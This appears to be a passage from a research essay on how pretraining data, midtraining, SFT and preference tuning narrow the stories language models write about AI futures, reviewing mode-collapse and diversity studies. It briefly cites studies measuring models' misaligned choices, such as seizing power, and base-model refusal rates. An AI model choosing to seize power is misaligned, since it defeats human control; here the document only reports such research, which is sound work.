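*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its researchers found a direction in the network activity of the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to the usual assistant character. They then pushed the base versions in the same direction and had them complete passages in which a speaker describes itself. The speakers tended to be helpful human types, so the link between this character and being an AI seems to arrive mostly during tuning.

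If so, a base model may have learned a kindly human helper and a dangerous machine as separate characters, and an AI system in one of its stories needn't resemble an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shares Janus's view of a base model as a source of many characters. It recommends adding good AI characters to the training text, as Tice and colleagues do.

### From choices to endings

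All these percentages measure which of two actions a model picks when it answers as an AI system, not how a story ends, so any conclusion about AI futures is an inference.

The inference has some merit, because the same network produces both kinds of text and the added documents included science fiction and film plots. A model that has learned that AI systems usually decline to seize power should presumably assign a lower probability to a seizure of power late in a novel.

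But a model might also learn that AI systems behave well in research papers and still write them as murderous in thrillers. A side experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They trained models on 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about specific high-stakes situations did. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and that the other documents closely matched the test questions, so genre may not be the cause. Still, kindness in fiction didn't transfer well to choices made as an assistant, and transfer from assistant behavior to fiction could be just as poor.

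Tice and colleagues have released their models, so somebody could check this directly by giving all four base models the sentence about the last human air traffic controller, drawing a few hundred continuations from each and counting how many end badly.

### Midtraining

Assistant prose has an influence partly because developers deliberately include it in training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase between pretraining and tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), this set typically combines good general text with questions and answers, instructions and other special formats. Making instructions 1% of the examples can greatly reduce how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) a model needs later.

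Olmo 3's base model went through this phase, and Ettinger and colleagues give a full breakdown of the text they used. Ordinary web pages make up 27% of it, questions and answers 14%, worked reasoning 8%, and instructions with responses 6%. Much of the rest is mathematics and code. Sources labelled synthetic account for about 57% of the total, and chat models wrote or rewrote much of that text. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions.

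The whole mix is less than 2% of the size of the pretraining text. But it comes at the end, and Tice and colleagues' timing experiments suggest that late text can have an outsized effect. Those experiments measured choices, not style, so the comparison is loose.

Ettinger and colleagues also tried midtraining on conversations that contained chat template markers. The resulting model kept producing the markers in its own answers, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The researchers kept the conversations but replaced the markers with blank lines, so the final base model learned from chats that look like ordinary paragraphs. If it starts answering a question in the middle of an AI future, the text will contain no stray marker to show the change.

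Developers have a good reason to include such data. In a test with an intermediate version of the recipe, adding instructions and worked reasoning to the training data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7, with gains in every group of tasks. Few people choose a base model to write fiction, so a loss of range there would be easy to miss.

### Base models that refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although refusal is perhaps the most recognisable habit of a chat model and many people assumed that only tuning could produce it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of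 the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests.

ChatGPT's answers on the web may explain the style of newer base models' refusals better than they explain why base models refuse at all. Qwen and Gemma, whose refusals often sounded like a chat model's, may have learned to refuse from those answers. But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

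Commenters on the post suggested other possible causes. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. The report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining on text written by earlier Qwen models and on "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data, but its developers hadn't said whether it did.

The prompts also explain a good deal of the base models' refusals. Kissane and colleagues formatted each request as a user's message followed by a blank for the assistant's reply. A comment under the post reports a test with Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt first described a polite and helpful AI assistant, though in many cases it replied that it didn't understand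 or couldn't help. Another commenter remarked that a base model would probably give a "henchman" fewer scruples than an "assistant".

Nobody in this discussion tested stories. Refusals are probably rarer in a newspaper page or the middle of a novel, because neither sets up an assistant who is about to reply. They should be more likely in scenes where a character talks to an AI system, and AI futures have many of those. Such an exchange can start to look like a chat log, so the model may write a refusal even when the character is a villain's machine.

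### AI-written text on the web, and base models without instructions

A developer who adds no chatbot text on purpose still gets some from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that is a main source of training text. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' known errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which puts it at roughly 11% then.

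These figures count a whole page even if only one paragraph was AI-edited. The share of AI text that reaches a model also depends on the developer's filters. AI text was most common on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites. A filter that favours well-known sites would therefore remove some AI text, along with a lot of human writing by people who aren't well known.

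Some developers have released base models without instruction data. ByteDance's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (August 2025) offered a 36-billion-parameter base model in two versions, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The company said this data improved most test scores but might affect research on tuning. The pair would also suit a study of AI futures, because any difference in how often the two versions drift into assistant prose should come largely from the instruction data.

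Arcee AI went further with TrueBase, an early checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announcement describes TrueBase as saved after 10 trillion tokens, "without any instruct data or LR anneals". LR anneals gradually reduce the size of training adjustments near the end of a run. The finished base model was trained on 17 trillion tokens and went through midtraining.

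Even TrueBase has probably learned from a great deal of machine-written text. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report that the company's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were web pages that language models had rephrased, sometimes as questions and answers and sometimes in a more educational tone. If all 8 trillion went into the full 20-trillion-token mix and were spread evenly, TrueBase would have seen about 4 trillion of them. Rephrasing an angry blog post about AI in these ways may preserve its argument but would probably make it less angry.

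A base model trained on assistant prose may already write partly like an assistant. If it does, comparing it with its chat version will understate how far the chat version has moved from human writing. LLaMA 1 and Pythia mostly avoid this problem because their training text is older, but they are much weaker writers, and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request.

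## How tuning narrows what a model writes

Even a base model that has learned some assistant prose still writes many other kinds of text. Tuning removes much of that variety. SFT does this because its example answers often come from only a few sources, and preference tuning because it shifts probability towards the answers raters prefer. Either stage can make a type of AI future rare even if nobody intended it.

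### Imitating a few teachers

If each request in the SFT data has only one example answer, a model minimizes its loss by giving that answer a probability of 100% and every other answer zero. Real models never reach this point, but training moves them toward it.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model learns from the examples into two parts, much as the earlier formula separated genre from continuation. One part is the choice of content, such as topic, setting and plot. The other is how to write an answer with that content, which is mostly what developers want to improve. SFT changes both, because the model learns to match the examples as a whole. Suppose the examples include 50 essays about the future of AI, and 45 end with wise regulation. A model that fits them closely will learn to write a well-organised essay, but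 also to end about 90% of its essays with wise regulation.

Springer and colleagues had base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but with ordinary prompts larger chat models wrote less varied stories, so the gap in variety between base and chat models grew with size.

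These were the companies' finished chat models, so later tuning stages may account for some of the gap. But the researchers also ran SFT themselves and found that the more closely a model fitted the tuning data, the less varied its stories were. Adding more examples reduced the variety further. The link between fit and variety would explain the trend with size, since a larger model can fit a narrow set of examples more closely.

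### Moving probability towards preferred answers

If *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer *y*, preference tuning usually aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that it started with:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base})$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The number β sets how much each unit of distance costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the distribution that achieves the best possible balance:

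$$\text{tuned}(y) = \frac{\text{base}(y) \times \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one, so each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. "Base" here means the model at the start of this stage, usually the SFT model, which is already narrower than the true base model.

Suppose a prompt about 2041 can lead to three kinds of ending. Before preference tuning, 25% of continuations end in catastrophe, 45% in muddling through and 30% in a balanced, hopeful way. We assume rewards of 0, 1 and 2, in that order, rather than measuring them on a real reward model. With β = 0.5, the factors exp(reward/β) are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Multiplying the original shares by these factors gives 0.25, 3.33 and 16.38, and dividing each by their sum gives new shares of about 1%, 17% and 82%. The table shows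 the same calculation for other values of β.

| Setting | Catastrophe | Muddling through | Balanced and hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| β = 2 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.03% | 3% | 97% |

At β = 0.5, the share of continuations that end in catastrophe falls from one in four to one in eighty. The ranking of endings also changes. Muddling through was the most likely ending at first, so only sharpening the original distribution, as a low temperature does, would have made it more common.

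This happens even when raters' preferences are weak. In the standard model of how people choose between two answers, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters pick the better-liked answer only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the better-liked answer's odds by exp(2), or 7.4, the same factor that separates neighbouring endings in the example. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among annotators can become a strong preference in the model.

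*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the air-traffic example, a think-tank masthead shifted probability between genres in much the same way. A user can delete a masthead, but the effect of the reward stays in the model.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the penalty helps. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a safeguard that maintains variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. That's right compared with having no penalty, when the best strategy would be to give only the highest-reward answer. But the example shows that a model can lose most of its range even with the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* goes further, arguing that under common settings, such as a weak penalty,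 the training objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution. If so, even a training run that fully met its objective would produce a narrow model.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it or use a different objective. For example, the reinforcement learning stage for Olmo 3 omits the penalty that the formula assumes. Under the formula, two hopeful endings with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so a model could stop writing catastrophes and still write many different hopeful stories. If it writes the same hopeful story every time, the cause must be something else, such as SFT or small differences in reward between hopeful stories.

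### The argument over mode collapse

Users noticed the narrowing before they knew which training caused it. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared davinci, an early OpenAI base model, with the tuned text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model nearly always answered that there was no single answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97.

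A developer might have trained a model to be evasive about controversial questions, but probably not to favor the number 97. Janus also found this narrowing in fiction that was unlikely to resemble the tuning data. In a story in the style of a web forum, LaMDA, a Google chatbot, hires a lawyer. In one continuation after another, the lawyer leaves just as the story is getting started.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs. At 1.9 the text mostly kept to the usual answer at first, but soon became incoherent. When Janus changed words in the middle of an answer, the model adjusted for a sentence or so and then often returned to the same ending. Janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

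The post's original title blamed RLHF. Janus later heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. The observations were still valid, but they were no longer evidence that RLHF was the cause.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, argued that RLHF wasn't especially to blame. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, which is closer to SFT than to RLHF. The newer text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, showed no fixation on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the reply found that the base model was not consistently more random than the tuned ones. It also suggested that SFT might be worse, because RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model and SFT does not.

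This evidence was thin as well. It came from only four prompts, and the original comparison used davinci, although the two tuned models had a different base model, code-davinci-002. The reply also reported that davinci reproduced the story of the departing lawyer. Somebody does leave in six of the ten davinci continuations listed, but the temperature was 0.3, which would make almost any model repetitive. An update to the reply acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower randomness after RLHF.

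One commenter objected more fundamentally that the randomness of the next token may be the wrong thing to measure. A model can have many plausible words at every step and still end every story the same way. The commenter's example was a model tuned with RLHF whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The objection seems right for AI futures, because a planner who reads twenty scenarios cares much more about whether they end differently than about whether each one was unpredictable word by word.

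*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs. Two people studying the same models could therefore blame different tuning stages for a loss of variety, depending on which kind they measured.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared whole answers from base and RLHF-tuned versions of Llama 2, drawing 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. To make the overall variety of short phrases similar, they used a top-p of 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models. Even so, for a typical prompt, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers, nearly twice the base model's share.

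The repeated passages, which the researchers call anchor spans, tended to appear in the same order with varied text between them. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end of an answer. The tuned models were also worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text, even after further training on it.

Li, Shi and colleagues hypothesize that a model writing a long, coherent answer can't plan around text it can't predict, so it uses a few reliable anchor spans as a blueprint. Their prompts were questions such as how Python differs from JavaScript, where good answers should share some content. An AI future has fewer points that every answer must include. Still, if its opening and ending behave like anchor spans, a user who regenerates a scenario several times could get new details in the middle and the same conclusion.

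### Where Olmo 3 loses its range

The debate about text-davinci-002 suffered from secrecy, since nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the company had trained it. Olmo 3 has no such problem. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras followed its 7-billion-parameter version through three lines of tuning that begin with the same base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
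- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their SFT begins from the Think model that has already been through SFT, and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. They then go through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, contested questions and stories. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for all models. For the main measure, they used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distances between answers to the same prompt. They removed the Think models' reasoning first, so only the final answers counted.

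The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Think | Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct | All 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct | Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero | All 15 | – | – | −7 | 93% |
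| RL-Zero | Stories | – | – | 0 | 100% |

Averaged over all tasks, nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during SFT, while Instruct went on to lose a good deal more during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues connect Think's steep early loss to its two teachers. They suggest that Think then had little variety left for DPO to remove, while Instruct still had some.

The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from a model that had already collapsed. Its 38-point loss is what remained after the broader examples had restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that a wider set of teachers helps, which is encouraging for developers who want more variety, but the two lines still ended with almost the same loss.

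The two lines differ less on stories, where SFT caused most of the loss of variety in both. Peeperkorn and colleagues, however, found that variety in narrative writing dropped most steeply at DPO. The disagreement suggests that the most damaging stage depends on the models and their data.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) provides a second check with an older model, OLMo 2 7B. On two sets of general prompts, diversity fell after SFT, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning. Think's small recovery in its last stage may therefore be unusual.

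### Counting effective stories

An average distance between stories is hard to picture, so Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains. For *K* answers, the calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair, where 1 means the same meaning and 0 means unrelated. It divides the table by *K* and finds its eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub>, numbers that add up to one and show how the variation is shared among independent directions. The score is

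$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score for sixteen stories ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to 16, if they are all unrelated. If the stories form four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is 4. Two stories with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

The Vendi score also depends on how common each type is. In the example with three endings, suppose stories with the same ending are identical and stories with different endings are unrelated. The score before tuning is then 2.9, close to the maximum of 3. At β = 0.5 it falls to 1.7, even though all three endings are still possible.

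On the story prompts, the base model averaged 6.9 effective modes, or distinct kinds of story, out of a possible 16. After SFT, the Think model scored 2.9 and the Instruct model 3.2, and the final versions of both scored 2.6. The base model would have scored 7.9 with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, so the shared settings if anything understate the gap. Switching off the Think model's reasoning raised its score only to 2.8.

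The tuned models' stories lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On a separate measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing, they were much more diverse than the base model's stories, scoring about 0.8 against 0.23. Someone who judges variety by skimming for repeated phrases could easily miss the narrowing.

Another chat model, GPT-4.1 mini, compared stories in pairs and preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues treat this as supplementary evidence, because model judges have known weaknesses with creative writing and human readers might choose differently, but the margin is very large. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's range and won about half of their comparisons with it, so keeping the range brought no clear gain in quality.

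The tuned model is probably the better choice for a planner who wants one readable scenario. A planner who asks it for sixteen will get well-written scenarios, but the equivalent of fewer than three distinct ones. The loss is similar on contested questions, with the score falling from 4.6 to 1.6 on prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Arguments about how AI should develop are arguably as close to those questions as to short stories.

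### Removing errors or removing good answers

A fall in diversity can be an improvement, as when tuning replaces a base model's eight different wrong answers to a sum with the right one. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among correct answers only. If the fall came entirely from removing errors, the correct answers would remain as varied as before.

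The result depended heavily on the task. For instructions with strict format rules, 83% of the fall in variety also appeared among the correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics and 38% for one set of programming problems. For another set it was below 10%, so almost all the lost variety there had come from code that didn't work.

The researchers could do this only for the six tasks whose answers a program can check. Stories weren't among them, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 was a loss of good stories. The Vendi score measures how much the sixteen outputs differ, regardless of quality, so some of the base model's measured variety may have come from text that drifted off topic or never became a story.

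The same problem applies to AI futures. A continuation about a failed harbour autopilot and one that turns into a subscription notice both raise the score, but only the first is useful to a planner. For a fair comparison, people would need to discard the unusable texts from both models before counting the rest, without treating uncomfortable futures as errors.

### Conflict and calm

Vendi scores measure how many kinds of story there are, but not which kinds disappear. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing that in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut published short stories at several points and had four versions of OLMo 32B continue them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table gives approximate shares of sentences by emotion for stories from *The New Yorker*.

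| Emotion | Base model | After all tuning | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 13% | 21% |
| Neutral | 13% | 45% | 29% |

Tuning took the model from using far more conflict than the human writers to using far less. Li, Zhu and colleagues stress this overshoot, but in percentage points the tuned model is closer to the human level than the base model is. In three other model families, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from between 55% and 68% in the base models to between 33% and 39% in the tuned ones. The human figure was 41%, slightly above the tuned models' range and well below the base models' range.

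Style also narrowed. Across stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human writers' did, and the fully tuned model's varied about half as much. Part of this narrowing may come from a difference in prompts. The base model received only the unfinished story, while the tuned versions received it inside a chat template with an instruction to continue. This difference affects the comparison between the base model and the SFT version, but not the later steps, where the format stayed the same and style variation fell further.

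Emotion labels don't measure how a plot turns out, since a story can end in catastrophe in neutral prose. Sadness also stayed fairly stable after SFT. Even so, these results make it risky to assume that a base model's AI futures are a neutral sample and that tuning has removed the dark part. If the same pattern holds for AI futures, the base model would write more conflict than human authors do, and the chat model would write less than they do.

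### Asking for the other ending

The evidence so far concerns what a model writes by default. A user can also ask a model to write about a catastrophe, so it matters whether tuning makes the model less able to do so.

Dierking and colleagues tested how tuning affects a model's answers to questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers reflecting opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They tuned models towards one side and checked them repeatedly during training. With SFT, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, the models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker.

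The models rarely refused. In most failures, they could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested value. Extra training on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to keep a cautious default without making other views hard to elicit.

The researchers deliberately made this training one-sided and don't claim that it represents commercial chat models, which learn from many kinds of data. The questions also had nothing to do with stories about AI. If something similar happens there, a model asked for a catastrophe will probably write a fairly mild one, because it has a weaker grasp of what the user means by the word. The results for free writing are somewhat more encouraging. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their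 own words, although that ability also declined with enough further training.

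## What comparisons of their writing show

Much of the evidence so far comes from software that measured stories, or from questions with two possible answers. Other researchers have compared finished pieces of writing, sometimes with human judges. Nearly all of them studied poems, short stories or replies to investors, so their results apply to AI futures only by analogy. The few experiments on writing about AI futures have serious gaps.

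### A poetry contest

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions: Meta's chat model, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after its full tuning. It used tasks in which predictability is a weakness. In hide-and-seek, for example, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and the tuned versions 31% to 53%. A player who hid at random would have escaped about 86% of the time.

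When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. By a standard measure, the tuned models' choices were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, or further. Tuning seems to have exaggerated a tendency the base model already had. Likewise, the ending a chat model most often gives to stories about AI could be one that its base model wrote fairly often.

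For the poetry contests, the researchers used the 70-billion-parameter versions of the base model, Meta's chat model and the full Tülu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, and the researchers randomly picked five of each model's poems on each topic. People recruited online then compared the poems in pairs. Some judged which poem was more original, some which was more pleasant, and some which they preferred. Each of the twelve contests had fifteen poems and 60 comparisons. The table shows how many contests each model's best poem won.

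| Question | Base model | Meta's chat model | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| More pleasant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the three models were equally good, the base model would win all four originality contests about one time in 81, so the result is probably not luck. But each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons, so the exact rankings are unreliable.

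The format also favors writers whose work varies a lot, because only the best of the fifteen poems wins. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, the worst of the three models, yet one of them came first. A base model might therefore suit someone who reads many drafts and keeps the best, though any single draft would usually disappoint. The figures also exclude some failures, since the researchers discarded any output that wasn't a four-line poem.

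Raters' preferences among poems were almost uncorrelated with originality (rank correlation −0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34). West and Potts suggest this may explain why tuned models write pleasantly, since tuning often relies on such preferences. If raters judge scenarios as they judge poems, preference tuning would favour pleasant futures over original ones.

Original writing isn't necessarily dark, however. The base model's most original coffee poem was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, which are unusual subjects but not grim ones. The contest supports the claim that base models write less predictably, but it doesn't show whether their AI futures go badly more often.

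### Lighthouses and village festivals

Two large studies describe the predictable stories that chat models write. Neither includes a base model, so they can't show directly how much of the sameness comes from tuning.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four chat models (a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) for stories, using five simple prompts such as "Tell me a story". They collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

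"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in 2,700 contemporary novels. The eleven words were also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text, even in the fiction. They were more common in the stories used for tuning, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share of stories with at least one of the words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

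Hamilton and Mimno therefore couldn't trace the lighthouses to a common pattern in the training text. Copyrighted characters and adult content both appear in many of the tuning stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from these and towards the safest stories that remain, but they leave this for others to test.

The preference-tuning formula shows how a rare kind of story could become the norm. Suppose that after SFT, a model uses at least one of the eleven words in 3% of its stories, as in the SFT data. To raise the share to 88.3%, preference tuning has to multiply the odds by about 240. With β = 0.1, this takes a reward gap of 0.55, which means raters would pick the lighthouse story only about 63% of the time. A mild preference for quiet, harmless stories could therefore have a very large effect, though this calculation doesn't show that raters like lighthouses.

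The four models come from different developers, but nearly all the common words appeared in stories from every model. A planner who asks several companies' chat models for an AI future may get less variety than the number of models suggests. The prompts were as vague as possible, though, and a request about AI in 2041 would rule out most stories about clockmakers.

In the other study, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked at plots. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total, asking for a 1,500-word "potential" Norwegian story, Angolan story and so on. The scenery changed from country to country, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Israel and Palestine, but the plot mostly stayed the same. In the typical story, someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that people have lost touch with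 their traditions, and puts this right by organising a community event.

In one story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, and a festival revives the village. Some Indian stories begin with a character who wants to leave home for an education, but many of these characters come back. The stories also sanitise real conflicts and play down tension.

Scenarios about AI are normally about change, so this plot would suit them badly. A chat model could still use the same structure, with AI as the disruption and a public consultation in place of the festival. The invented chat answer about 2041 has roughly this structure. A researcher would have to count how many real answers do.

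Rettberg and Wigers connect the plot to patterns in the training data, and mention Hallmark films, a line of very similar feel-good television films, as a human precedent. They have no base model for comparison, so they can't separate the influence of the training data from that of tuning. An older study of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models (Hamilton, 2024) found that mode collapse grew worse over successive versions of GPT-3.

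### Whether base models are darker

To show that base models write darker futures, researchers need to compare the mood or outcomes of a base model's writing with those of a tuned version of the same model. Very few have done so. The closest study of fiction, Li and colleagues' *Narrative Flattening*, found far more conflict in the base model's continuations than in the fully tuned model's. It also shows how much the answer depends on which human writing is used as the standard.

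The researchers used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. Conflict or surprise appeared in about 41% of sentences in the human-written endings from *The New Yorker*, 26% in those from the workshops and 23% in those from the website. A model that used these emotions in a fifth of its sentences would seem subdued compared with the *New Yorker* endings but almost normal compared with those from the website. Whether a model's AI futures seem too dark or too cheerful therefore depends on which human writers it is compared with.

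Tuning also made the model less responsive to the kind of story it was continuing. The human stories from the three sources differed clearly in style, but after all stages of tuning, the model's continuations differed less than a tenth as much. If this carries over to AI futures, changing the opening from a thriller to a think-tank report would affect a chat model's style less than a base model's, though the chat model's plots might still change.

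The pace of the stories also became more even. Human writers stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. Li and colleagues measured how much the size of these jumps varied within each story. For *The New Yorker*, the variation was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after SFT and about 22% below by the end of tuning. A scenario that moves in even steps from adoption to regulation to recovery may be easy to read, but it leaves little room for sudden change.

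*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs* (Sabat, 2026) comes closer to forecasting. It compares human replies to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum about risky investments, with AI models' replies to the same posts. The chat model's replies were consistently more optimistic about prices than the human ones, and also more optimistic than those of a base model with the same architecture and pretraining text. Telling the chat model to answer as a professional investor reduced the gap with human replies but didn't close it.

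The matched models do differ in tone when they make statements about the future. But the chat model may have been agreeing with the person who posted rather than expressing general optimism, since someone who has just bought a stock is often already bullish. If asked about AI futures, a generally optimistic model would reassure a worried user, while an agreeable one might describe a catastrophe in line with the user's fears.

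Some evidence also hints that tuning doesn't simply make models cheerful. The blog post *How RLHF Makes AI Gloomy* quotes an Anthropic study of emotion concepts inside a language model, in which activity linked to introspective states increased after tuning. Such activity is at most indirect evidence about the plots of stories, so the finding is only a reason not to equate "tuned" with "cheerful."

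Decoding can also change the mood of stories, even when two models use the same settings. Suppose one word decides how a story ends, and the model gives 40% probability to a single hopeful continuation and 5% to each of twelve disasters. At temperature 1, 60% of the stories end in disaster. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving the hopeful ending a weight of 0.16 and the twelve disasters a combined weight of 0.03. After rescaling, about 16% of the stories end in disaster.

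The low temperature favours the hopeful ending because all of that ending's probability is on a single option. If there were one standard robot uprising and twelve kinds of hopeful future, the same temperature would make the stories darker. In real stories the ending depends on many word choices, so the effect would be harder to predict. Researchers who report the share of bad endings at only one low temperature could easily mistake this effect for a property of the model.

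### One-sentence scenarios

Kozachek's early experiment with one-sentence scenarios about Europe also compared the models' output with human writing. The human set contained 1,080 scenarios on twelve topics, drawn from 238 reports by public institutions. Each model wrote the same number of scenarios.

The experiment included fine-tuned versions of davinci, the base version of GPT-3. Kozachek found that the original model tended to give undesirable results and trained two versions on the human scenarios, one for four passes and the other for six. The experiment therefore compares a base model fine-tuned on one kind of text with models that had broader tuning.

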